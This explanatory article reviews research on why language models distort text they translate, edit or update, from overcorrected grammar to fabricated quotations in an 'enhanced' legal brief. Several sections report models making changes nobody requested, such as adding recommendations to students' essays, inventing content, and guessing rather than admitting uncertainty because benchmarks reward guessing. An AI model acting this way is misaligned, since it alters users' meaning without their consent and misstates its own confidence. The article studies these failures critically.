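Contributors kept trying until they found something that most of the systems got wrong, so the 60% figure is not Gemini's error rate in ordinary use. They could test against several systems, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Luna was not one of them but also failed most of the examples, so the examples are not difficult only for the models that contributors tested against. Google and OpenAI have since released newer models, which may do better.

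The benchmark is more useful for showing why models fail. When Zouhar and colleagues included the rules in the prompt, the average pass rate rose from 7% to 90%. In some cases the rule almost states the answer, for example by saying that "babka" in one sentence means the pastry. But the models could evidently produce most of the correct translations. When they had to write their own rules first, the pass rate rose only to 13%, because they rarely identified the trap.

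The 2026 WMT task on specialist terms seems to have produced a similar result. Its findings paper, listed in the conference programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* (2026), is subtitled "The Hard Part is Finding the Terms, Not Using Them".

People overlook these traps as well. Zouhar and colleagues had 22 people who knew both languages rate translations of 317 examples. Without the rules, the raters gave the contributors' translations an average of 81 out of 100 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 77. With the rules, they gave 91 and 68. Some of that shift may reflect the contributors' opinions about what matters, since each contributor wrote both the translation and the rules. Without the rules, all six automatic judges in the study did worse than the people, scoring Gemini's translations above the contributors'.

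### The Wikipedia translations

AI-assisted translations on French subjects brought errors into English Wikipedia, even though models perform well in both French and English. 404 Media reported the case in early March 2026. The translators worked for the Open Knowledge Association (OKA), a non-profit that pays people monthly stipends to expand Wikipedia and relies on language models for most of the work. According to a job posting, OKA had published more than 1,500 articles.

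Wikipedia's editors found the problems. One of them, Ilyas Lebleu, checked a reference in a draft about the La Bourdonnaye family, who were French nobles. The draft cited a specific page of a book for the family's origins, but that page did not mention the family. Other articles had swapped sources or added sentences with no source, and one on the 1879 French Senate election had paragraphs that cited unrelated material.

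A wrong page number might have come from the original article, in which case a faithful translation would repeat it. That explanation is much less likely for swapped sources and added sentences. A reference also needs little or no translation, so the model mostly has to copy it.

Lebleu spot-checked "the first few translations that were listed" and found errors there too, which suggests that the editors had not picked out only the worst cases. But a few articles out of more than 1,500 are not enough to estimate an error rate. The models' errors are also hard to separate from the translators', since according to the editors' discussion, many of the translators had very poor English and did not read through their work. OKA had previously recommended Grok, and switched to ChatGPT and Claude after finding them more accurate in an in-house study.

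The editors allowed OKA's translations to continue. They decided that any OKA translator with four valid warnings within six months, for content that its sources do not support, will lose editing rights at the next such error. Editors may then delete that translator's work unless someone in good standing takes responsibility for it. Wikipedia also requires all editors to check machine translations.

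The job posting listed pay of $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week, with an expected output of five to 20 articles a week, depending on their size. A translator who produced 20 articles in 40 hours would have two hours to translate each one and check every reference. OKA's founder, Jonathan Zimmermann, told 404 Media that translators are paid by the hour with no fixed quota, and that some of the bad cases came from people who had produced unusually many articles for the time they spent. He acknowledged that "errors absolutely do occur" but said that translators must check their text against the cited sources and that senior editors review samples. OKA has since added another step, in which a second model checks each finished draft against the original for discrepancies and omissions. Zimmermann said early results were promising and OKA would consider formal peer review if this was not enough.

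## Does a model asked to edit leave the rest of the text alone?

A translation replaces the source text's words but should keep its meaning. An edited text should also keep most of the words, so a model can make an error just by changing something that was fine. How much it may change depends on the request. The table lists six common requests, ordered from least freedom to most, each with an unrequested change that a model might make to the notice about the library's roof repairs.

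| Request | What the model may change | Unrequested change |
|---|---|---|
| Format it as a list | Layout | "3 March" becomes "3 March 2026" |
| Correct the grammar | Errors in spelling, grammar and punctuation | "repairs to its roof" becomes "essential roof repairs" |
| Polish it | Wording and sentence structure | Members "should" return books to the museum, not "can" |
| Make it friendlier | Tone | The library will reopen "better than ever" |
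| Simplify it | Vocabulary, sentence length, some detail | Members can return books to the museum, with no mention that this ends when the library reopens |
| Update it, because the work will take eight weeks | Whatever the new fact affects | The closing date moves too |

In a formatting task, every changed word is an error that software can find by comparing the two versions. Making a notice friendlier requires different wording, so someone must judge whether the meaning is still the same. Error rates for the requests lower in the table therefore depend more on the marker's judgement.

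### Correcting grammar

Minimal-edit correction means fixing what is clearly wrong and leaving the style alone, which is presumably what most people want from a grammar check. To test it, researchers take sentences that people have already corrected in this way, give a model the uncorrected versions and compare its changes with the human ones. *Precision* is the share of the model's changes that match a human correction. *Recall* is the share of the human corrections that the model also made. The usual overall score is

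F₀.₅ = 1.25 × precision × recall ÷ (0.25 × precision + recall),

which gives more weight to precision. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) explains that these tests treat a wrong change as worse than a missed error.

Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 4,384 sentences from a standard test set. They first asked the models to fix all grammatical and spelling errors and to copy any sentence that had none. All seven models overcorrected. Their precision was often below 45%, which means that more than half of the changes matched none of the human correctors' changes. They then told the models to make "MINIMAL, PRECISE edits" and not to paraphrase or improve the style. In a further version, they added eight worked examples and a list of 25 error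 types.

The table converts the precision and recall of one of the three strongest models into counts per 100 errors in the text.

| Instructions | Errors corrected | Errors remaining | Unneeded changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 51 | 49 | 38 |
| Minimal edits only | 31 | 69 | 13 |
| Minimal edits, with examples and error types | 41 | 59 | 21 |

Telling the model to limit its changes prevented about two-thirds of the unneeded ones, but also two-fifths of the correct ones. The instruction seems to have made the model less likely to change anything, and only slightly better at telling errors from matters of taste.

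These counts somewhat overstate the model's mistakes. If it corrects a real error in a different but acceptable way, the comparison records both a remaining error and an unneeded change. Many of the unneeded changes are also mild. Karpo and Chernodub describe the usual ones as synonym swaps, polishing and rephrased clauses, which annoy a careful writer but mostly don't change the facts. The score does not separate these from changes of meaning.

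Better instructions can help a lot. With a prompt that Karpo and Chernodub had refined for Google's models, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached an F₀.₅ of 78.3 on a separate set of sentences, close to the 78.7 scored by the best single model trained specially for the task. Even with perfect recall, a score of 78.3 requires a precision of at least 74%, so at most about a quarter of Gemini's changes were unneeded. One of the five examples in the prompt is a sentence that needs no correction. Similarly, the developers of the specially trained model gradually raised the share of sentences without edits in its training material.

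### Clean text gets the most unneeded changes

Precision also depends on how many errors the text contains. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (Goto, Sakai and Watanabe, 2026) tested three small open-weight models on several kinds of English. The table gives the precision of each model's corrections.

| Model | Text with few errors (%) | Text with more errors (%) | Text where corrections for fluency also count (%) |
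|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.4 | 58.4 | 72.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8 | 52.3 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36.0 | 54.8 | 76.7 |

On the cleanest text, four out of five of Llama's changes matched no human correction. Some of these may have been added remarks such as "Okay, this is the corrected sentence", which also count as changes. Goto and colleagues had told the models to return only the sentence.

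A little arithmetic explains most of the pattern. Suppose a text has *e* errors per thousand words, and the model corrects a share *r* of them and makes *c* unneeded changes per thousand words. Its precision is then

*r e* ÷ (*r e* + *c*).

A model that corrects 60% of errors and makes five unneeded changes per thousand words has a precision of 86% on a text with 50 errors per thousand words. On a text with five errors per thousand words, the same model has a precision of 38%, only because there are fewer errors to correct.

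This affects the people who have most reason to be careful. A professional who pastes in a report with three typos will get back mostly unneeded changes. When someone writing in a second language submits a text with many errors, a much larger share of the changes will correct real errors. Tests on learners' writing therefore probably overstate how well models would lightly edit a lawyer's contract.

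### Fixing one bug

Models also change too much when they edit code, where the smallest correct edit is easier to identify. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) tested models on buggy programs for which the smallest fix was already known. Many strong models produced a working program but changed much more of the code than necessary. GPT-5.5, at high reasoning effort, repaired 82% of the programs on the first attempt, but its excess changes were more than four times as large as those of Claude Opus 4.7.

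Claude Opus 4.7 combined a high rate of successful repairs with small edits, so a model can repair code well without rewriting it. The models were simply asked to fix the bug, and a programmer who also asks for the rest of the code to be preserved may get better results. But a test that only checks whether the program works will not detect unnecessary changes, just as a reader who only checks that the typos are gone will not notice a reworded sentence.

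### Does a grammar check change the meaning?

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, tried to measure changes in meaning directly. They used 86 essays that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT, arguing for or against self-driving cars. Each student had revised their essay after receiving an expert's comments. The researchers asked GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku to revise the same first drafts, using several instructions. They then used a program to turn each version into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and took the distance between two lists as a measure of how much the meaning had changed.

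They conclude that models significantly alter the meaning even when asked only to correct the grammar. In their best example, a student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. Claude's grammar edit said that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which is close to the opposite. It also removed "perhaps" and added a condition about when the country would be ready. The edited sentence no longer makes sense, because it uses a favourable comparison to support an unfavourable conclusion.

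The detailed results suggest that such cases are less typical of grammar checks than the conclusion implies. In the main analysis, the models received the expert's comments along with the instruction. Those comments covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so a model told to revise for grammar was also looking at a request for better arguments. Without the comments, grammar edits moved the essays much less:

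| Model | Grammar edit without expert comments | Grammar edit with expert comments |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.033 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.013 | 0.042 |

The comments roughly tripled the distance. The middle column represents the case of someone who pastes in an essay and asks for a grammar check.

For its "minimal" edits, the study also used the prompt "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which asks for a new version of the whole text. As would be expected, this changed the essays much more than grammar edits did. On a second measure of meaning, without expert comments, the distance was 0.35 for Gemini and 0.24 for GPT-5 mini, compared with 0.04 and 0.05 for grammar edits. The study never asked the models for minimal edits, so it can't show that they ignore such a request.

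These distances have no natural unit and are averages over whole essays. They measure the size of a change, not the harm it does. The small distances for plain grammar edits therefore suggest little rewriting, but they do not show that the edits preserved every conclusion.

### Polishing

When Abdulhai and colleagues simply asked three models to revise students' drafts, the models used 57% to 90% more adjectives than the drafts and 40% to 60% fewer pronouns. The students' own revisions typically changed the frequency of each type of word by less than 5%. The models also used 37% to 54% more words with positive associations and 24% to 38% more with negative ones. The essays lost much of their personal voice, and all three models changed them in broadly similar ways.

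The edits also removed some arguments. One student's introduction gave objections to self-driving cars, including the cost to other parts of the economy and situations the cars could not handle, before concluding that the benefits were greater. GPT-5 mini kept the conclusion but reduced the objections to a remark that the technology was "imperfect". It also added a recommendation the student had not made, that continued investment was the responsible course. A newspaper editor might shorten the objections to save space, but would ask the writer before adding a recommendation.

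It is harder to say how many of these changes were unrequested, because "Revise the essay" is a broad instruction. The comparison with the students is also not entirely fair, since students may change little in order to finish sooner. Some writers might prefer a bolder rewrite, but one who wanted only smoother sentences would have to notice what the model had removed and put it back.

The best-known figure from this study, an increase of nearly 70% in essays that take a neutral position, comes from a separate experiment on writing, not editing. In that experiment, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, 55 of them with access to GPT-4o mini. The increase was among those who let the model write much of the text. People who used it mainly for information or advice wrote essays similar to those of people without access.

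### The "enhanced" legal briefs

A request to improve a text can permit almost any change, including the addition of new material. This may explain the fabricated quotations in *Noland v. Land* (2025), an employment case in the California Court of Appeal. The plaintiff's lawyer, Amir Mostafavi, filed an opening brief with 23 quotations from earlier cases. The judges found that 21 of them were fabricated, and that his reply brief contained many more fabrications.

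Most of the cited cases were real but did not contain the quoted words, and a few did not exist. For example, the brief quoted a 2011 decision, *Schimmel v. Levin*, on the rules for repeated motions for summary judgment (a ruling that decides a case without a trial), but that decision does not mention summary judgment. The court fined Mostafavi $10,000 and ordered him to give his client a copy of the opinion.

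Mostafavi told the judges that he had written the first drafts himself, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT, and then checked the results for errors with other AI tools. He admitted that he had not read the enhanced versions before filing them. He similarly told the Daily Journal that he had drafted the appeal and then used ChatGPT as the final step.

The quotations were clearly fabricated, because the judges looked for them and could not find them. Mostafavi acknowledged that AI had produced them, and the court accepted this. But the only evidence that ChatGPT inserted them while polishing a finished draft is his own account. The opinion does not reproduce his drafts or his instructions to the model, so it does not show which quotations were in the text before he gave it to ChatGPT. His written response said that he had relied on AI "to support citation of legal issues", which sounds more like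 research than polishing, and the judges wrote that he had used AI tools to draft the briefs. They did not need to decide how the quotations got into the briefs, because a lawyer must read the cases he cites in any event.

If his account is accurate, the case shows how editing can turn into open generation. Quotations from earlier decisions make a legal argument more persuasive, so a request to strengthen one can lead a model to add them. The user's draft does not contain these quotations, and a model without access to a law library can only write them from memory. The supplied text would then guard against errors only in the parts the model kept.

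### Changing the tone

Asking a model for a different tone can also introduce qualities that nobody wanted. In *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language*, Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt (2025) looked for such side effects in two small and now old models, Mistral 7B Instruct and Llama 3 8B Instruct.

The researchers first estimated how each of 210 words and phrases, such as "witty" or "manipulative", pushes a model's output. Each estimate is a direction in the space of numbers that the model uses to represent its input. They flagged a pair of phrases as a likely problem if the two had almost the same direction but three people all agreed that asking for one should not produce the other. To test the flagged pairs, they had the model answer 100 ethical questions and then edit its answers to fit a given quality as closely as possible. GPT-4 compared each edited answer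 with one that the model had edited without a named quality.

When Llama 3 edited its answers to be "humorous", they became more demeaning in every case. Editing them to be "enthusiastic" made them more unpleasant in 75% of cases. Mistral's "witty" edits were more harassing in 78% of cases and more incendiary in 97%.

These percentages are high partly because Jones and colleagues were looking for the worst pairs. They also come from comparisons, so an answer counts as more demeaning even if it is only slightly less respectful than the plain version. Most jokes about an ethical dilemma would meet that standard. GPT-4's verdicts on these comparisons seem sound, since they matched the human verdicts 97% of the time when three human judges all agreed.

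The researchers ran a similar test in which the models wrote articles, letters and other pieces from scratch, which allows a rare comparison of editing with free writing by the same models. The table gives the average share of trials in which the unwanted quality increased. "Other pairs" are pairs that people considered incompatible, chosen without using the estimated directions.

| Model and pairs | Editing (%) | Free writing (%) |
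|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, flagged pairs | 85.6 | 79.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, other pairs | 43.2 | 48.1 |
| Mistral 7B, flagged pairs | 71.0 | 66.5 |
| Mistral 7B, other pairs | 44.0 | 36.6 |

Working from a text did not make these models noticeably better at adding one quality without another. The two tests used different subjects and partly different phrases, so the small differences in the table mean little. The models also edited their own answers rather than a user's text. Still, it makes sense that a source text would not help much with tone, because the model already has the information it needs. It has learned to associate humour with put-downs, and it applies that association in both tasks.

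Supplying a text may still help a model get facts right. When Llama 3 wrote freely, its "enthusiastic" pieces were more dishonest 97% of the time. One article about the James Webb Space Telescope announced the discovery of water vapour in the atmosphere of Mars as a possible sign of life. If the user had supplied an accurate article and asked for more enthusiasm, the model would have had the telescope's real findings to work from, though it could still have overstated them.

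### Simplifying

Simplifying falls between editing and summarising, because the model may drop detail but should keep whatever the reader needs. Suppose a hospital leaflet says, "Most patients can stop taking the tablets after two weeks, unless their doctor has advised otherwise." A model asked for plain English might write, "You can stop taking the tablets after two weeks," which is easier to read but wrong for some patients.

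Simplifying a text without changing its meaning is difficult because words such as "most" and "unless" make a sentence harder to read but also limit what it claims. Peters and Chin-Yee found that models often removed such limits when they summarised medical research, even when asked to be accurate. Models probably make the same mistake when they simplify a text, although rewriting a leaflet sentence by sentence creates less need to leave things out than condensing an article into a paragraph.

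### Updating a document with new facts

When a user asks for an update, the model must make every change that the new fact requires and no others. *The Last Mile Is the File* (2026), which introduces a test of editing office files, calls the two ways of failing under-editing and over-editing. In one of its tasks, an analyst wants to correct California's electricity total for January, which a workbook gives as 20,705,477 megawatt-hours when it should be 20,075,477. A slide chart and some written conclusions also depend on that figure. A model under-edits if it corrects only the workbook, and over-edits if it corrects everything but also rewrites the raw records. A rule to change as little as possible would not help here, because the correct edit covers several files.

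Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 37,990 updates to the introductions of Wikipedia articles for *DocMEdit*. Each update consists of an introduction as it stood in November 2023, the version a year later, and sentences stating the new facts. The model had to turn the old introduction into the new one. People then labelled the errors in 100 outputs for each combination of model and method.

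| Type of error | Share of errors (%) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invented content | 78.4 | Adding a nickname to a biography when no new fact mentions one |
| Ignored update | 8.6 | Leaving a village's entry unchanged despite news about its district |
| Change of style | 7.7 | Rewording the definition of the middle class for no reason |
| Misunderstood fact | 5.3 | Replacing a description of the municipality of Aremark with one of Østfold, its county |

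Invented content and changes of style are both unrequested changes, and together they make up 86% of the errors. This percentage does not measure how often an update went wrong, because it is a share of the errors rather than of all outputs.

The study is also a poor guide to how a current chatbot would handle an ordinary request. Zeng and colleagues were mainly testing techniques for changing what a model knows, some of which alter the model's internal parameters and damage its writing. They chose older models (GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, Llama 2, Mistral 7B and DeepSeek-V3) that would not already know the new facts. The task also required the model to combine the supplied facts with its own knowledge to write the new introduction. That makes a model more likely to add things from memory, which must account for some of the invented content.

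The results for DeepSeek-V3, by far the strongest of the five models, are the most relevant, particularly with the three methods that put the new facts into the prompt. With those methods, it preserved 89% to 92% of the named people, places and other entities in the passages that should have stayed the same. Llama 2 preserved only 36% and 49% with two of the same methods. By a similar measure, DeepSeek-V3 used only about half of the new information. It dates from late 2024, and newer models may well do better. But people update some documents every month, and a model could lose more of the original with each update.

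## Why do models alter text that is in front of them?

When DeepSeek-V3 updated Wikipedia introductions, it lost about a tenth of the names that should have stayed. The old version was in its prompt, so missing knowledge can't explain this. A model normally edits a text by generating the whole text again, token by token, so it can make a mistake even in words that should stay the same.

### Small risks over many tokens

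Suppose that each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming out wrong, independently of the others. The chance that a document of *n* tokens contains at least one error is then

1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ.

For 3,000 tokens, or a little over 2,000 words, the chance is about 26%. The table shows the chance for other lengths and for a risk one-tenth as large.

| Length (tokens) | Risk of 1 in 10,000 per token (%) | Risk of 1 in 100,000 per token (%) |
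|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 3,000 | 26 | 3 |
| 30,000 | 95 | 26 |

These risks are illustrative, and real errors aren't spread evenly across a text. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly a small model, Qwen3-8B, favoured the correct next token over the closest alternative while copying. The margin was large for most tokens, and the errors were concentrated where it was close to zero.

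Spreading the risk unevenly across tokens barely changes the chance of at least one error. If 2,970 of the 3,000 tokens have no risk and the other 30 each have a 1% risk, that chance is still 26%, but any error will be in one of those 30 tokens.

Dependence between errors matters more. If each error spoils ten tokens in a row, the same average error rate affects only about 3% of documents, but damages each one more. Real errors do seem to cluster, since repeated editing harms documents mainly through rare, large failures. The 26% therefore mainly illustrates that a tiny risk per token can be a large risk per document.

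### How a model copies

Language models copy through attention, a mechanism that lets the model draw on any earlier token when it chooses the next one. Many models develop induction heads, parts of the attention mechanism that find an earlier place where the last few tokens also occurred and make the token that followed them there more likely. If a model retyping the library notice has just written "will close on", an induction head can find the same words in the original and make "3 March" more likely.

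This works well as long as the last few words occur only once in the source. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Under Repetition*, found that leading models copy random strings of letters almost flawlessly, but with long runs of the same letter they sometimes stopped early or went on far too long. Every position in such a run has the same neighbours, so matching them doesn't indicate how much of the run has been copied.

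*Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a task that resembles ordinary office work. In June 2026, the team gave five models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, lists of 200 to 500 readings from simulated physics experiments. The models had to turn each list into a Python list without changing any of the numbers. All five got a substantial share of the lists wrong, and they did worse on longer ones.

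Wen and colleagues deliberately chose data that repeats, such as readings from a regular wave. In a separate test of three models, they kept the length at 1,000 and varied how much of the string repeated exactly. The more it repeated, the less often the models copied it correctly. Wen and colleagues suggest that models combine matching of nearby text, which repetition disrupts, with a rough estimate of position that works only for familiar lengths. This explanation rests partly on the inner workings of small models that they trained to copy, so it may not fully describe the large ones. They also ran three of the five models with little or no reasoning, and more reasoning might have helped.

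Ordinary prose repeats itself much less than a wave does. Insurance policies are more worrying because they may have almost identical clauses for buildings and contents, with different limits. A model that matches nearby words could reproduce the buildings clause with the contents limit.

### Tests of exact copying

Even fairly small models can copy normal prose very well. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) reports that open-weight models copied passages from recent scientific papers perfectly but made scattered errors on shuffled Lorem Ipsum, the mock Latin that designers use as filler. This is probably because grammar and meaning usually point to the correct next word in a scientific paper but give no help in shuffled Latin.

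Models do worse when they must also decide which words to copy. *SEER* (Sampath, Aran and Provost, 2025) asked models to pick out the exact phrases in a sentence that express emotion. For three small models, with three to eight billion parameters, 12.3%, 15.2% and 16.3% of the returned phrases did not appear in the sentence, even ignoring capitals and punctuation. The rates were 5% or less for larger models that had to reproduce the whole text with the phrases marked. The sentences were transcripts of unscripted speech, which models may tend to tidy up.

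Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test that included a much newer and larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The models had to find and reproduce clauses from contracts, supporting passages from medical and biological papers, and pieces of code. The table shows how often the output matched the expected text exactly. The middle row gives results for the same small model after extra training on the tasks.

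| Model | Contracts (%) | Papers (%) | Code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16 | 77 | 80 |
| Qwen3-8B with extra training | 96 | 94 | 98 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 56 | 77 | 97 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed on 44% of contract clauses, but an output could fail without any miscopied words if the model chose the wrong clause, stopped a sentence early or included an extra sentence. Extra training raised Qwen's score on contracts from 16% to 96%, so the original model could probably copy the words but had trouble with what to include and how to lay it out.

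Some of the errors were plain miscopying, however. While reproducing a long random key, Qwen wrote "Ipv" where the source had "IPv", with everything around it correct. When asked to extract a full laboratory procedure, it stopped after the first sentence and left out how the researchers had treated the control cells. Zhang and colleagues then added a small program that adjusts the model's choices at such uncertain points. Across three small models, this raised the average share of exact matches from 52% to 70% without retraining the models, which supports the idea that many of the errors occur when a model is choosing between nearly equal options.

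Models can also become reliable at mechanical tasks they used to get wrong. *Last Words* (2026) reports that at least one of the latest leading models has practically solved the task of turning numbers such as "1,204" into words. A few years ago, this was a standard example of a task that neural networks could not be trusted with.

### The pull toward likely wording

A language model learns mainly by predicting what comes next in ordinary text, so it tends to produce likely wording. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence that this affects tasks with a fixed answer. It tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on puzzles that can be solved by following a rule, such as putting a reversed sentence back in order. The models were much more accurate when the correct answer sounded natural, even though the rule was the same either way. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy.

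| Task | Likely answer (%) | Unlikely answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse a list of words | 97 | 53 |
| Translate from Pig Latin | 83 | 28 |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83 | 2 |
| Decode a simple cipher | 51 | 13 |

In one experiment, McCoy and colleagues changed one word in ordinary sentences to a similar but unexpected one, then asked two models to decode the sentences from a cipher. GPT-4 decoded "collaborate with otters" as "collaborate with others", and "a very beige responsibility" as "a very big responsibility". Both models produced the expected word more often than the correct one. McCoy and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by McKenzie and colleagues, in which models asked to repeat a sentence containing a typo often corrected the typo.

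Bayes' rule helps to explain why this happens in some tasks more than others. For two candidate words,

odds after reading the source = odds before reading it × strength of the evidence in the source.

Suppose that "others" is 10,000 times as likely as "otters" in that sentence before the model takes the source into account. If the model is copying plain text, the source might raise the odds of "otters" by a factor of ten million, making it 1,000 times as likely as "others". If the model is decoding a cipher that it handles badly, the source might raise those odds by a factor of only 100, leaving "others" 100 times as likely as "otters". The numbers are invented, but McCoy and colleagues explain their results in the same way. The less well a model has learned a task, the more it relies on what is likely in general.

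Translating and editing presumably fall between plain copying and decoding. Leading models chose a feminine Czech word for two male nurses, which is consistent with this because the evidence that the nurses were men was only indirect.

Models can also introduce ideas from the request into the text. In one of the harder ciphers, the correct answer was "This decision was influenced by the political climate of the time". GPT-4 wrote "This decryption was engineered by the programming language of the time", apparently because the instructions were about decoding. A request for a more "urgent" letter might similarly lead a model to add a deadline, though this experiment doesn't show that.

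Ciphers and scrambled sentences are very different from office documents, and McCoy and colleagues chose them because models would make errors on them. GPT-4 is also old. In a follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and found better results overall but the same pattern. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It also tended to use more reasoning tokens when the answer was unlikely. Today's reasoning models are far stronger and may make such errors only on much harder tasks.

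Models' tendency to favour likely wording is often useful, since a writer who asks for an edit usually wants "teh" changed to "the". It does harm when the unusual wording is correct, and in many documents the unusual part matters most. For example, if a lawyer has negotiated an exception to a standard clause, an edit that restores the standard wording removes that exception.

### Long texts

Long documents give a model more tokens to get wrong and more passages to confuse with one another. Vectara found more hallucinations in summaries of longer articles, and Wen and colleagues' models copied long strings correctly less often than short ones.

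Neither result shows that a model makes more errors per sentence when the text is long. If a model copies 90% of 500-token strings perfectly, the same error rate per token would give perfect copies of about 66% of 2,000-token strings. Wen and colleagues attribute the decline partly to models having learned a method that works only at certain lengths. That is plausible, but their stronger evidence comes from a test of repetition, with the length fixed at 1,000.

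These tests also lengthen the input and the output together. When a model condenses a 100-page report into one page, the input is long but the output is short, so the model has little text to copy incorrectly. The danger is that it never uses a detail on page 70, which a copying test barely measures.

### When the source disagrees with memory

Suppose a company's annual report names a new chief executive, but a model's training data contain many articles about the previous one. When the model summarises the report, it should give the new name, but this isn't guaranteed, because the report and the training data both affect the probabilities it uses to generate each word.

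It is hard to tell whether a model alters a text because the text conflicts with a memorised fact or because different wording is more likely. The old name is both a memorised fact and the name that most often follows the company's. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to change facts in a text while keeping the new wording equally natural. The otter experiment was not designed to do this.

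Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, give a hint of how a model might process such a conflict. They passed source texts and finished answers through small open-weight models and looked for the layer (a stage of processing) whose attention to the source best separated faithful answers from hallucinated ones. This layer was 67% to 86% of the way through the network for answers to questions, and 16% to 67% for summaries. Singh and colleagues think that questions make the source compete with remembered facts, and that this competition is resolved in late layers.

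This evidence is only suggestive. The small models were reading answers that older models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 had written, so the measurements don't show what happened when the older models wrote them. The results for summaries also differed widely between two sizes of Llama 3, at 64% of the way through the smaller model and 16% of the way through the larger one. The competition is the researchers' interpretation, and they did not test it by planting conflicting facts.

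Memory can also add to a source without contradicting it, as in DeepSeek-R1's benign additions.

### Training for helpful answers

After a model learns to predict text, its developers train it further to give answers people find useful. If the people or programs rating those answers prefer complete, polished ones, this training will encourage the model to add background, smooth out hesitations and polish sentences nobody asked it to change. That would fit the overcorrected grammar and the added recommendations in students' essays.

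The evidence for this explanation is mostly indirect. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) tests whether models can follow instructions that conflict with habits learned in training. One task asks the model to put typos in six listed adjectives in a passage and change nothing else. In the failure it describes, the model added some typos, but fewer than requested. Perhaps training to write clean text interfered, but the model may just have lost count.

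The evidence is clearer that training can change how closely a model sticks to a text. Extra training had this effect on Qwen3-8B with contract clauses, and the specialised grammar corrector relies on the same effect. Neither case shows that ordinary training rewards additions. A good test of that would compare a model's edits before and after it learns from people's ratings.

### Why free writing goes wrong

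Errors in open generation mostly have a different cause. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

A birthday follows no pattern, so a model cannot work it out from other facts. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, relate generating correct statements to the simpler problem of judging whether a statement is valid. They consider a test in which half the statements are valid and half are errors. They prove that, under certain conditions, a model's error rate when generating statements is at least roughly twice its error rate on this test. A model that has never seen somebody's birthday can't tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. It will misjudge up to half of the test, so nearly all the dates it generates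 can be wrong.

For facts like these, they estimate the error rate from how often each fact appears in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training. Facts that appear many times, such as Einstein's birthday, cause few errors. The result assumes that the model's confidence roughly matches how often it is right. It doesn't make hallucination inevitable, because a model can always say "I don't know".

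Kalai and colleagues argue that models rarely express uncertainty because most tests penalise it. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and an abstention earn none, guessing can only help. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for expressing uncertainty. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, and deducting *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model that is 80% confident would then lose one point on average by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1), so it does better to abstain.

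Kalai and colleagues' account explains invented birthdays much better than it explains "four weeks" in a summary of a notice that had "six weeks". They acknowledge this limit with an example. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The model receives the word as a few tokens, such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", not as letters. DeepSeek-R1 got the right answer, 1, by spelling the word out first. They note that searching for more information may not help with such mistakes, because the model already has the information it needs.

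### What a source text changes

A source text largely removes the problem of rare facts if it states those facts and the model sticks to the text. The problem returns when the model adds something that isn't in the source, such as a new quotation in a legal brief.

Models also still guess when they are given a text to work from. If the source omits a point that the finished text seems to need, a model trained to give complete answers may fill the gap, as GPT-4o perhaps did in its business overviews.

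Models tend to favour likely wording in both kinds of task, but this probably does more harm when they work from a source. When a model writes freely about a familiar subject, the most likely statement is often true, and the lack of an unusual phrase doesn't matter if nobody asked for one. In a translation or a light edit, it is an error to replace an unusual phrase in the source with a more likely one.

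Other causes of error arise only when the model is given a source text. It can copy a limit from the wrong clause, overlook page 70, or name the old chief executive when the document names the new one. These risks are small for a short, ordinary text with little repetition, which is probably what most people have in mind when they call editing safe. They are greater for a long contract with similar clauses, exact figures and a few non-standard terms.

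## Do errors build up when a text is edited again and again?

When a model edits a document several times, each output becomes the source text for the next edit. For example, someone may ask a model to reorganise a budget on Monday and convert its amounts to another currency on Wednesday. If Monday's edit drops a payment, nothing in Wednesday's source text shows that the payment ever existed, so even a faithful conversion will preserve the mistake.

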